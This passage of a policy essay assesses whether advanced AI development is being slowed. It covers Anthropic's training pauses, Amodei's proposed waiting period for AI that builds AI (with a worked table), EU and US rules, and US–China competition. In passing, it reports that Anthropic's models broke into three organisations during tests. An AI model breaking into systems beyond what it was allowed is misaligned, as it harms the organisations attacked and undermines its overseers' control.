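Anthropic has nonetheless held back more than once. Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. At the end of August, the company said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its own models broke into three organisations during tests. It then put off pretraining its next model for six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the announcement. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies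 are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay is hard for outsiders to check. As techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and the company alone will decide when its security is good enough. But the article also gives a reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Investor-protection law therefore makes the promise more credible, although it doesn't fix any dates.

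The delay may have cost Anthropic very little money. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with 27 percent going on serving paying customers and the rest, about $6.5 billion, on training, research, free users and the like. Stopping all the spending in that second group for six weeks would save about $1.5 billion. The actual saving must be much smaller, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and free users still need service, but according to the article a slower pace could make the company more profitable. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, by 8 percent in early trading according to a report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors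 thought about the delay, but they clearly didn't panic.

The more serious loss would be in competitive position, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if its security work is not good enough by January. That decision would be a better test of its restraint than the first six weeks, especially if OpenAI or Google had moved ahead by then.

### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

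Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. He proposes a law with risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of progress at the frontier. To limit that pace, he prefers to stop companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Unlike Aguirre's limit on computing, such thresholds would not weaken as algorithms improve. But somebody has to set the thresholds and measure models against them, and Amodei gives no values.

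The speed limit is more definite. After a company trained a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days for itself. To see what difference the length makes, suppose that the research for the next model would take six months with the old model's help, and that the new model speeds it up as soon as the company may use it. The research would then take, in months:

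| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Ten times as fast | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

With a modest speed-up, a 14-day wait hardly matters and a 90-day wait adds 50% to the research time. With a large speed-up, the 14-day wait adds two thirds, and the 90-day wait makes the research take more than five times as long. The rule would therefore restrain companies most in the situation that worries Amodei, when AI does most of the work of improving AI, and nobody would have to measure how fast the new model is.

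The exception for safety work is the weak point, because the company decides which research counts as safety. Amodei also describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Some critics consider the whole approach too mild. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill.

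### Rules that somebody can enforce

The European Union has gone furthest with binding rules. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. It can demand documents, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from the same month, but according to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

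American states have passed laws too, including one in Illinois on audits and one in California that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz doubts that such paperwork constrains anyone much. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the California law and keeps a separate one as its real policy.

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. A few days earlier Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He had also just hosted the Chinese president, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The channel may help them avoid a misunderstanding,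 but neither has agreed to slow AI development. Dnews notes that the politics may change in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress.

| Measure | Who can enforce it | Does it slow the most capable models? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission | Only if the Commission acts against a model |
| California's law | The state | No |
| White House accord | Nobody | No |
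| US–China talks | Nobody | No |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses | The companies themselves | Yes, for a few weeks |

Enforceable measures have little effect on the pace of AI development, and the measures that did slow it depend on the companies' goodwill. None of the earlier restraints relied on goodwill. Even the European moratorium on GM crops, which had no legal basis, came from governments that could overrule the seed companies.

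The American government gives little support to binding limits partly because it fears that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this fear is exaggerated. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them, for example by training on the output of American models. If American companies built models as before but released them six months later, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the real gap might widen.

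Limits on development itself are riskier. If progress depended only on computing power, and leading companies used four times as much each year, a company that gave up half its computing would face a one-time delay of six months. That would use up nearly all of a six- or seven-month lead, but less than half of a 13- or 14-month lead. The case for acting alone therefore depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following the leaders, which is hard to measure from outside. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

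### Which view the record favours

So far the record fits the view that control depends on competition, substitutes and timing better than it fits the other two. Companies stopped work after an accident made the danger plain, and for periods that were short compared with their lead over rivals. Anthropic's February policy makes this condition explicit. The government with the most influence over the leading companies has declined to slow them, citing competition as a reason. European lawmakers, who have no leading AI company to protect, were more willing to write binding rules. AI also has no substitute like those that made the CFC ban cheap, and companies are not close to finding one.

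The leading companies released new models throughout, which fits the view that technologies cannot be stopped. But nobody enforced a stop and saw it fail, so the record can't show that a stop is impossible. The record also slightly contradicts the claim that technologies cannot be steered, because OpenAI changed how it trains and monitors its models and kept some of Astra's abilities from the public. It gives the least support to the view that societies often refuse technologies, since nobody has refused advanced AI and the Sanders–Casar bill is only a proposal.

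This is weak evidence. Most of the pauses followed the Hugging Face attack, so they are closer to one observation than to five. The companies are also the main source for what they did and why. If another company paused without announcing it, or promised caution and carried on as before, the record would not show it.

The record is also very short, since Amodei published his first essay less than three months before his second. A promise with an even chance of being broken each month would still last three months one time in eight. The outcomes of earlier cases were not clear at the same age. Five months after Three Mile Island, nobody could have known that American companies would start almost no reactors for decades. Taiwan's legislature changed course only at the end of a phase-out that had taken years.
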